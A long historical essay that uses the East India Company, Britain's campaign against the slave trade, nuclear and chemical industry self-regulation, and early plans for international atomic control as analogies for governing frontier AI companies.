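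The Board soon established its authority over the Company's directors. In 1788 it ordered four royal regiments to India at the Company's expense. The directors objected, but Pitt had Parliament confirm the Board's power, with a limit on how many troops it could charge to India. Other parts of the 1784 Act achieved little. Officials had to declare on oath the wealth they brought home, but Parliament repealed this rule after two years. A special court for crimes committed in India seems never to have sat. The Act also condemned conquest as "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, annexed so much territory that the Company was soon in financial trouble again.

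Parliament could also impeach individuals. Edmund Burke led the campaign against Hastings, whom the Commons accused in 1787 of extorting money from the raja of Benares and the princesses of Awadh, among other offences. A scandal was enough for Parliament to act, even when the Company didn't need a loan or a new charter, and Parliament could impeach Hastings although the proprietors had protected him. The House of Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him on every charge. The Company gave him a pension, and when he returned to the Commons in 1813 to give evidence on its behalf, members stood out of respect.

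### From the charter renewals to the Crown

The Company's trading privileges ran for fixed terms, so it regularly needed Parliament to renew them. For a long time Parliament sold the renewals. In 1744, for example, it extended the monopoly in exchange for a loan of more than £1 million at 3%. Even after 1784, an expiring charter brought reform only if somebody with influence wanted it. In 1793, as war with France was beginning, Parliament renewed the charter for another 20 years with few changes.

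In 1813 British merchants wanted the Indian trade because Napoleon had closed European ports to them. The Company answered that a rush of Europeans into India would lead to abuse of Indians. There was good evidence for this, but the argument also suited the Company because it wanted to keep its monopoly. Parliament opened the trade with India to all British subjects and left the Company its monopoly of tea and of trade with China, the source of most or all of its commercial profit. It also set aside 100,000 rupees a year (about £10,000) for education in India, while allowing shareholders a 10.5% dividend that cost about 60 times as much.

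Merchants and reformers had more influence by 1833, a year after the Reform Act had widened the British electorate. Parliament ended the Company's remaining monopolies and made it wind up its commercial business, leaving it only its role in government. Its shareholders secured good terms, with dividends of £630,000 a year from Indian revenues and a rule that Parliament could buy them out only at £200 for every £100 of stock. Indian taxpayers paid about £25 million in these dividends over the next 40 years and had no say in the arrangement. The 1833 Act also provided that religion, birth or colour should not bar anyone from Company office, but no Indian entered the senior civil service until the 1860s.

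The 1853 renewal had no fixed term, so Parliament could end the Company's rule whenever it liked. It reduced the number of directors from 24 to 18, six of whom the Crown would eventually appoint. It also introduced competitive examinations for the civil service, which took away the patronage the directors had kept in 1784.

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. British forces crushed it, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and armies to the Crown and replaced the Board of Control with a secretary of state for India. John Stuart Mill, a senior Company official, had drafted the Company's protest against the transfer. He pointed out that ministers had shared responsibility for the Company's policies for decades. He also thought that a body at some distance from party politics would govern India better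 than a minister who knew little about it.

The government of India now answered to Parliament, but no Indian could vote for an MP or for a legislature in India. Elections to Indian legislatures began decades later, and at first very few people could vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Europe, the threat of revolution led elites to grant the vote. The revolt in India instead led to a change of rulers and more British troops. Britain could bring in soldiers from elsewhere, so it had less reason to offer the rebels a share of power.

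### Whether rule in India improved

Historians broadly agree that officials took less in bribes and private trade after the 1780s, but not on whether this did much for Indians. Romesh Chunder Dutt, an Indian economist and former official, argued in *The Economic History of India* (1902) that heavy land taxes and the steady transfer of revenue to Britain kept Indians poor. Both could continue even if officials were honest. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy doubts that the transfers explain so much of this poverty, and gives more weight to poor soils and unreliable rain.

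Nicholas Dirks argues in *The Scandal of Empire* (2006) that the trial of Hastings turned the violence of conquest into a story about one man's misconduct, and so helped make the empire itself respectable.

Supervision from London clearly did not make Indians safe from famine. The famine of 1837–38, half a century after Pitt's Act, killed about 800,000 people in northern India, and the famine of 1876–78, under the Crown, killed more than five million. Both began with drought, and comparing them with the famine of 1770 cannot isolate the effect of Parliament's control.

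### Chesterman's comparison with technology companies

Chesterman argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that today's technology giants rival the Company's power in the early nineteenth century, when, he says, it controlled half of world trade and had its own army. He grants that they have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence may be greater. He treats 1858 as a nationalisation that governments might repeat if AI became so important to security or the economy that regulation was not enough. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) compares the Company with SpaceX, and the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises Allison Stanger's argument that AI companies are repeating colonisation at greater speed. Dalrymple concludes that states can control corporations but that today's governments lack the nerve to do so.

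The figure for world trade looks too high, because in 1813 the Company could clearly show a trading profit only on tea. Chesterman also writes that the 1858 Act dissolved the Company, but it survived without territory until 1874. The larger problem is that by 1858 the Company had been under ministers' orders for 74 years and had given up trade, so taking it over was closer to ending a government contract than to seizing a working AI company.

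The Company of 1772 is a better match. It made decisions that could ruin millions of people abroad, and the legislators who were supposed to supervise it knew far less about its business than it did. It had friends in Parliament, much as AI companies now spend heavily on American elections. People outside the United States today are also in a position like that of the people of Bengal, because they would gain no vote even if Congress made AI developers fully accountable to it.

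The Company's sovereignty has no real parallel. It taxed people and made war, and its power depended less and less on permission from London. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), which draws on records of 16,740 Company meetings, finds that as the Company grew through wars, it stopped treating its authority as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament. According to the NSW Bar Association's *Everything old is new again*, an English court refused to hear an Indian ruler's claim against the Company on the ground that its power was "in fact that of a state". The Association compares this power with the rules that Google, Meta and Twitter impose on their users. But a farmer in Bengal could not escape the Company's taxes the way a user can leave a platform. A dangerous AI model, however, could harm people even in countries where its developer has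 no territory, staff or customers.

AI companies also have no charter that expires, and an American corporation can normally exist indefinitely. The East India Company had to ask Parliament to renew its charter about every 20 years, so interest groups could prepare their demands in advance. A legislature that wanted a similar opportunity would have to create one, perhaps by requiring a licence to train frontier models that lapsed unless legislators voted to renew it. A developer that had borrowed too much to build data centres might also need a public rescue, as the Company did in 1772, and the government could attach conditions.

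Foreign rivalry was also less of an obstacle to regulating the Company in 1773 than it is to limiting AI developers now. The Company's wars had already ended French influence in southern India, so Parliament could discipline the Company without much fear of losing Bengal to France.

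## Britain and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade

Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade when Parliament banned its own subjects from it in 1807. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). No foreign power forced Britain to stop, and the captives, like the people of Bengal, had no say in British politics. After the ban, Britain spent sixty years trying to make other countries give up the trade too.

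### How abolitionists won the Act of 1807

Campaigners founded a national committee against the slave trade in London in 1787. They did not yet campaign against slavery itself, because the West Indian colonies depended on it. The trade was an easier target, and they expected that planters who could no longer buy new slaves would treat their existing ones better.

Dissenters, who were Quakers, Methodists and other Protestants outside the Church of England, provided most of the abolition campaign's money and organisation. They let Anglicans such as William Wilberforce speak for the cause in public because the ruling class distrusted Dissenters for supporting other reforms. Abolitionists sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1791–92. The second set carried about 390,000 signatures, more than the number of people who had elected that Parliament. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned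 against the trade although they expected to lose African customers if it ended.

Supporters also stopped buying sugar that slaves had grown. Thomas Clarkson, who travelled the country collecting evidence for the committee, estimated that 300,000 people joined the boycott of 1791–92. Women, who had no vote, could take part. The boycott spread the argument into ordinary households but did not ruin the planters, whose output was still rising in 1805.

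The Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the Lords blocked it. The French Revolution then frightened Parliament out of most reform. Ministers arrested radicals and banned large meetings, and abolition looked like a French idea after France freed its colonial slaves in 1794. Abolition bills failed in the Commons in six different years between 1795 and 1805.

Later in the war, events favoured the abolitionists. Napoleon restored slavery, so British MPs could support abolition without seeming to copy France. Pitt's death in January 1806 brought in a coalition under Lord Grenville and Fox, who both wanted to end the trade. They first introduced a bill, presented as a war measure, to stop British subjects from supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies. According to Martinez (2008), *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, it passed the Commons easily,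 before defenders of the trade saw how much it mattered. The defenders then gathered more than 400 signatures against it in Manchester, and within hours abolitionists responded with over 2,300. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that the bill's patriotic wording fooled anybody. Parliament passed the complete ban early in 1807.

Few Dissenters could vote in 1807, so fear of losing their votes does not explain why politicians passed the Act. Kaufmann and Pape think conservatives accepted abolition because it was the least damaging concession they could make to public opinion. A wider franchise would have changed who governed Britain, while abolition hurt mainly planters and slave merchants.

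Dissenters gained real electoral power with the Reform Act of 1832, after which they made up about 21% of voters. From 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in national elections, so either could lose office if Dissenters turned against it. In 1833, after petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, Parliament voted to free the slaves in the West Indies and pay their owners £20 million. In 1841 a government fell when 33 of its MPs deserted it over a plan to admit slave-grown foreign sugar on equal terms.

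### From seizures to treaties

Parliament's ban left foreign traders free to take over the business. West Indian planters had fought the ban, but once it bound them, they wanted their foreign competitors to lose their supply of slaves too. During the war, the navy could stop foreign ships under the law of war, and British courts condemned many that carried slaves. The navy lost that power when the war ended. In 1817, in the case of the French ship *Le Louis*, a British court ruled that the navy could not search a foreign vessel in peacetime unless it was a pirate or a treaty allowed the search. France had already promised to ban the trade, but its promise gave Britain no right to enforce the ban.

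British voters and petitioners pushed their government to seek treaties against the slave trade. When the peace terms of 1814 let France resume slave trading for five years, more than 750,000 people signed petitions in protest. The foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, privately thought it wrong to force abolition on other nations, but he sent his negotiators back to seek it. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, the European powers condemned the trade without setting a date for ending it.

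Britain got further by bargaining with countries one at a time and paying them. It promised £400,000 to Spain and £300,000 to Portugal, and forgave what Portugal still owed on a £600,000 loan. Treaties with both in 1817, and with the Netherlands in 1818, allowed each side's warships to search the other's merchant ships. The Portuguese treaty left most of the trade to Brazil untouched, because it banned slaving only north of the equator.

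The navy kept a West Africa Squadron on patrol from 1819, with fewer than ten ships before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the peak at over 14% of the fleet, while Martinez cites an estimate of between a sixth and a quarter. By Marginal Revolution's count, British patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Traders nevertheless shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. They could often escape a search by changing flags, since France allowed searches only from 1831 to 1845 and the United States refused them until 1862.

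### Courts with judges from two countries

Under the treaties, a captain who seized a slave ship had to bring it before a mixed commission, a court to which each government appointed a judge and an arbitrator. Each treaty provided for one court on British territory and one on the partner's. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose which arbitrator would cast the deciding vote. Nobody could appeal the court's decision.

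When a court condemned a ship, it freed the captives and auctioned the vessel. The two governments shared the proceeds, and the captors usually received a large part of the money. The court had no power to punish the crew. If it found the seizure unlawful, the ship could sail on with its captives.

Martinez calls these the first international human rights courts. By her count, they heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. The results varied greatly from place to place, with about 65,000 of those people freed in Sierra Leone.

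| Seat of the court | Ships condemned | Ships released |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 484 | 29 |
| Havana | 48 | 7 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 |
| Luanda | 5 | 6 |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 |

The busiest courts were often less international than the treaties intended. They sat in a British colony whose government supported them, and when judges died of tropical diseases, Britain replaced its own quickly while other governments left seats empty for years. British judges alone decided 81 of the 109 cases in the Anglo-Brazilian court at Sierra Leone. A Brazilian judge took part in the other 28, and the two sides disagreed in ten. Each time, the arbitrator, who was chosen by lot, voted with his own country's judge, so the draw effectively decided the case. The British judges also took guidance on the law from the Foreign Office.

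The governments did close some loopholes. At first a court could condemn a ship only if it had slaves on board. Spain agreed in 1835, and Portugal in 1842, that shackles, planks for a slave deck or far more water than the crew needed would be enough evidence. The courts condemned at least 225 ships that had no captives on board.

From 1830 to 1845 nearly one in five known slave voyages ended in a mixed court. The true share was probably lower, because historians compiled the list of voyages partly from court records. After 1839 Britain turned increasingly to its own courts, as first Portugal and then Brazil became unwilling to cooperate.

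### What happened to the people freed

The courts could free people only if the navy had searched and seized their ship lawfully. *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, a study of four cases in Sierra Leone, finds that the captives' release depended on this and not on any rights of their own. In one of the cases, in 1834, the judges reluctantly returned the *Maria da Gloria* to its owner because it flew a Portuguese flag and the navy had captured it south of the equator. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, later told the British judges at Rio that this had been a mistake, because the owner lived in Rio and the ship should therefore have been treated as Brazilian. His correction came too late to help the people who had been on board, but he told the judges to apply that rule in future.

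Captives often had to wait on the ship while the court deliberated, and the authorities in Havana and Rio generally refused to let them land. In the second half of 1838, ten ships came before the Anglo-Portuguese court in Sierra Leone, and from two to 31 people died on each between capture and judgment.

Africans who survived aboard captured slave ships received a certificate of freedom, but many were then forced to work for others. The 1807 Act allowed officials to enlist freed Africans in the British forces or bind them as apprentices for up to 14 years. Thomas Perronet Thompson, governor of Sierra Leone from 1808, denounced this apprenticeship as slavery under another name, and the British government recalled him. Officials in Cuba hired freed people out to private employers and often renewed the terms. Brazil required 14 years' service and kept many people for longer. From the 1840s Britain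 also sent tens of thousands of people from captured ships to the West Indies as indentured labourers.

Under the emancipation law of 1833, former slaves in the West Indies also had to serve an apprenticeship. British abolitionists campaigned against it with mass petitions, and Parliament ended it in 1838, two years early. There was never a campaign of that size for the people freed from slave ships.

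### Force against Brazil and African rulers

Britain used force when treaties failed. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and Portugal accepted a stronger treaty three years later. Parliament passed a similar law against Brazil in 1845. The next year it stopped favouring sugar from British colonies, and British purchases of Brazilian and Cuban sugar increased the demand for slaves in both places. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. That September Brazil passed a law against the trade, and this time it enforced the ban.

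Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic trade, a figure that depends heavily on attributing Brazil's decision to end the trade to British coercion. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* disputes that reading, arguing that neither Britain's actions nor military force alone can explain the outcome, and that the law and the Brazilian state's own capacity also mattered. Many Brazilian politicians feared slave revolts after years of heavy imports. Martinez takes a middle position, arguing that Britain needed both force and law.

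Britain also pressed African rulers to sign treaties against exporting slaves. One naval captain told Parliament that an agreement with chiefs in East Africa had helped reduce the trade there. Rulers who refused risked attack. In 1851 the navy bombarded Lagos, drove out its king, Kosoko, and installed a rival who signed. Britain annexed the town in 1861.

Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain could not have planned the campaign as a route to empire, because its West African bases had little use except for suppressing the trade until the European conquests of the 1880s. But abolition could still serve as an excuse for conquest later. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that the fight against the slave trade produced a new idea of intervention, in which states enforced a humanitarian rule by arms, and that abolition became a guiding norm for "civilisational" action. Leopold II of Belgium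 exploited this norm by presenting his rule in the Congo as a war on slave traders, while his agents forced Congolese villagers to collect rubber.

### What the campaign cost and why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05 percentage points of the cost. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, including 0.55% from the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54% from exports to the British West Indies. The published items add up to 1.95%, which matches the total only if the 0.17% for lost exports to West Africa is left out. Those exports may overlap with the supplies to slave traders. The estimate assumes that Britain would otherwise have kept these markets for decades, so it is much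 less certain than a record of government spending.

Even a much lower figure would count against the best-known economic explanation. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished the trade because its sugar colonies were already declining and industrial capitalists no longer needed them. Later historians found that the decline followed abolition. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850. The evidence better supports another economic motive, that planters wanted to handicap foreign rivals, but the planters had little political influence left by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press other countries hardest.

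Kaufmann and Pape attribute the campaign to religion and party politics at home. Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption they saw in the aristocracy and the established Church, which denied them equal rights. Many also feared that God would punish Britain for slavery, so they were willing to accept great sacrifices to end it. Politicians who cared less about slavery went along with them to gain legitimacy or stay in office, much as elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory make concessions to avoid something worse.

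This explanation fits the timing well, but Kaufmann and Pape accept that they cannot test a general theory on the one case they drew it from. They also say little about how enslaved people's own actions helped end the trade and slavery. The Haitian Revolution had destroyed France's richest sugar colony, so by 1807 MPs had less reason to fear that a rival would profit from abolition. After a slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned chapels, which turned more British voters against slavery.

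### National law and international courts

The order of events supports the case for reform. Parliament banned British traders from the slave trade more than a decade before the first mixed court opened, and no foreign government would have taken Britain's proposals seriously if British ships had still been carrying slaves. Slave imports to Brazil and Cuba also ended only when the authorities there enforced their own bans.

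But British law alone gave the navy no right to search Spanish or Portuguese ships in peacetime. The treaties made these searches lawful, and the courts handled the cases of about half the people British patrols freed. When Britain later acted alone, it could argue that it was enforcing promises other governments had made. The new institutions extended a reform that Britain, a powerful state, had already adopted, and they depended on its navy and money.

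An American law on frontier AI would meet a similar limit, because it would not bind Chinese developers, and some companies might move their work abroad, much as slave traders changed flags. Inspectors would have a harder task than the navy had, because slave ships had to cross the open sea, while a data centre stands on the territory of a state that can refuse entry. Britain could burn ships in Brazilian harbours because Brazil was weak, but it backed down when the United States objected to its attempts to check ships flying the American flag, in 1841 and again near Cuba in 1858.

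## Self-regulation by nuclear operators and by chemical companies

Parliament imposed reform on the East India Company and British slave traders, but two American industries tried to reform themselves, each after a disaster. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the electricity companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and in 1989 the main trade association of American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care. In both industries, companies agreed on standards that went beyond the law, and the government kept its powers over the companies.

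### How INPO judges a plant

INPO's leaders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that by May 1979 many in the industry had seen the need to help one another focus on safety. Operators had strong reasons to do so, because another accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law requires all operators to help pay for a major accident at any one plant.

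INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team that includes staff from other operators watches people work and compares what it sees with standards the industry helped write. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the aim is excellence, not just compliance with regulations. The team then presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes this feedback as sometimes painful.

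INPO also grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps the grade confidential. At an annual meeting, INPO's president shows the chief executives every company's grades by name. The head of a badly run company must therefore face peers whose own plants might be closed if that company has an accident. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the reactors' insurer, which the operators own jointly, considers the grade when it sets them.

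INPO inspects weak plants earlier and more often. During its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut a plant or delay its start-up until they had fixed particular problems. It cannot order a shutdown, but the NRC can.

INPO's directors are all executives of the companies it judges, which could make it lenient. However, the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the operators gave INPO ample authority to press individual members for change because they recognised that any one company's actions affected them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament. The book describes an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and gives self-regulation much of the credit. Nobody can test that claim cleanly, because almost every operator joined INPO at about the same time, leaving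 no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident.

### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for years. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988).

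INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive so. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again when managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 he met the two top executives privately after operators mishandled the control rods. The NRC also reported sloppy work and complacency that June, and its chairman later met the chief executive. In October 1986 INPO's inspectors saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

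On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The company's own investigators then heard allegations that essentially every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive in the preceding months. Some operators had played video games. Pate's chronology includes no earlier INPO finding that operators were asleep, although INPO inspectors had visited the plant five months before the shutdown.

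The company's recovery plan mainly blamed the operators. In August Pate told the board committee that senior management's approach had not changed and that improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO graded the plant 5 again, and the NRC rejected the claim that the problems lay mainly at the plant. When INPO asked for the records of the internal investigation, the company refused, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

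INPO later asked for Pate's letter to be made public. Austin resigned on February 3, 1988, after the letter was published, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). TMIA quotes INPO as calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company also received a civil penalty, which the NRC (1988) confirmed was the largest ever for a utility. The commission's chairman, Zech (1988), promised not to allow a restart until he and his colleagues were satisfied that the public was safe. The first reactor restarted in 1989.

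INPO had recognised that Peach Bottom was badly run more than two years before the NRC shut it down, but its private warnings did not bring lasting change. Austin left only after the NRC had closed the plant and INPO's criticism had reached the board and the public. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and that INPO twice revealed an assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, at least, the NRC ordered the shutdown before INPO wrote its letter.

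### A programme without penalties

The chemical industry had lost the public's trust by the time it started Responsible Care. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made participation a condition of membership. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

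The codes required companies to follow procedures but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

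King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each plant, they estimated the normal emissions for its size and line of business, and measured how far the plant was above or below that level.

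Firms in the programme were dirtier than others in the same line of business when it began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The evidence for slower improvement is weaker, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, largely because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox concluded that some firms had probably joined to improve their image without doing the work.

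### Worse on pollution, better on accidents

A firm might join such a programme because it finds pollution hard to cut, and its slow progress would then be weak evidence about the programme itself. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger therefore looked for outside pressures that affect whether a firm joins but not what a particular plant emits. An early draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has less to lose by joining, but the pressure does not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana, so any effect of joining should show up there. The method would mislead if Dow also took cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

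*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership of the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled about four years of that decline. An earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the model. The exact size of the increase is therefore doubtful, but neither the draft nor the final paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

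By contrast, the programme appears to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examines 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had more accidents than other firms (1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12). But after allowing for plant size, hazards and firms' reasons for joining, the paper estimates that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

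That estimate calls for caution because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. It also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other firms. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants at other firms, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66. They found no clear effect on fatal accidents alone.

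Both findings can be true because preventing accidents often saves a company money, while reducing emissions often does not, so a member could prevent accidents and still neglect emissions. An explosion can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers also want to avoid accidents. Managers can prevent some accidents fairly cheaply by focusing more on safety, which the programme encouraged through self-audits and regional meetings where chief executives put pressure on laggards. To cut toxic emissions, by contrast, a company may have to redesign its production process or buy new equipment, and some of the chemicals it had to report were otherwise unregulated.

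Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned visits from federal safety inspectors than non-members did, although members' overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

From 2005 the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor. King and Lenox had hoped that outside checks would let the programme fulfil its promise, but later studies found little sign of this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though serious accidents are rare, so it could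 have missed a modest improvement. The results were probably disappointing because the auditors certified companies' management systems, and a company could pass without reducing its emissions.

### Why INPO had more force

In both industries, an accident at one company hurt the others. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that accidents at one chemical firm harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. This protection benefited the members but also gave them less reason to police one another.

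Companies that would all suffer from one company's accident may set up a safety scheme together, but the shared risk does not ensure that each will comply. Suppose that a safety measure costs a company $3 million, saves it $2 million in expected losses and saves each of 50 other companies $1 million. The industry saves $52 million in total, but the company that pays is $1 million worse off. It will comply only if doing so earns a reward or avoids a penalty worth more than $1 million. A nuclear operator that did not comply could face higher insurance premiums, humiliation before its peers and, ultimately, a shutdown. A chemical company risked losing its membership of the industry association, but the association had never expelled anyone for poor performance, and most chemical firms did business without belonging to it. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, an early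 study of Responsible Care, warned that such a scheme might have to coerce a minority of free-riders to keep the majority's cooperation.

Penalizing a failure also requires someone who can detect it. INPO and the NRC each sent their own inspectors to nuclear plants. The chemical association relied on its members to report on themselves. Outsiders could look up chemical emissions in a public database, but researchers needed years to compare plants fairly and had no power to punish anyone.

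The nuclear industry had other advantages. INPO had only 27 members when the NRC described it, and King and Lenox point out that government regulation of electricity reduced competition among them. A company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. INPO may find it harder to influence newcomers. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place acknowledges that INPO has communicated little with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors.

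After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the federal commission on the spill, considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. He wanted a similar body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission agreed in its final report that oil companies would not reduce the risks enough without effective government oversight. But the report's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* also argued that oversight would not be enough unless the companies changed their attitude to safety.

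### Secrecy and candour

Critics object that INPO's secrecy protected companies from the public. People living near Peach Bottom did not know in early 1986 that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade, so they had no chance to demand its closure. The company could also keep telling outsiders that things were going well, as it did as late as November 1987.

INPO's defenders reply that operators would hide their mistakes if journalists or lawyers could read what they told inspectors. A federal appeals court gave this view some support in 1992. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, had sued the NRC for safety reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence. The court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

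The need for candour is a good reason to keep interviews and accounts of mistakes confidential, but a weaker reason to hide a plant's overall grade. Companies might, however, argue harder over a grade they knew the public would see. The public does not depend entirely on INPO, because the NRC publishes its own assessments. Secrecy also let INPO put pressure on a stubborn company by threatening to tell the board, the regulator or the public what it knew.

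### The frontier AI industry

Frontier AI has few leading companies, as nuclear power did, but it lacks most of INPO's other strengths. The companies share some risk, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they also compete hard, and one company's failure might send its customers to a rival. They have no jointly owned insurer that charges a careless member more, and no industry body that grades them in front of one another or can close one down. Outsiders see little of their safety work, and the auditors due under the White House Accord may check procedures more than results, as the chemical industry's auditors did. The American government's restriction of GPT-5.6 suggests that the industry has a regulator of sorts, but unlike the NRC it issues no licence that it could withdraw.

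## International control of atomic energy from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused the terms, and both countries went on building weapons. In 1957 governments founded a weaker body, the IAEA, which inspects the kinds of plant that the proposed authority would have owned. Sam Altman of OpenAI and others have called for an equivalent body for AI.

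### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Neither did, but the idea gained official support after the bombing of Hiroshima. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls.

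Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, and three company executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that the obvious solution, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, would fail.

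The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected relying on inspection alone, mainly because making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs are largely the same work. An inspector at a lawful plant would therefore have to judge what its owners intended. A single enrichment plant, which concentrates the rare form of uranium used in bombs, might require 300 inspectors to check accounts, instruments and staff. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and the inspectors would soon fall behind the people they were watching and not know how to look for a factory that used a method they had never heard of.

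The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. It would mine and refine the world's uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, make plutonium and do any research on atomic explosives. It would license governments and companies to do the safer work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine and running small research reactors and some power stations.

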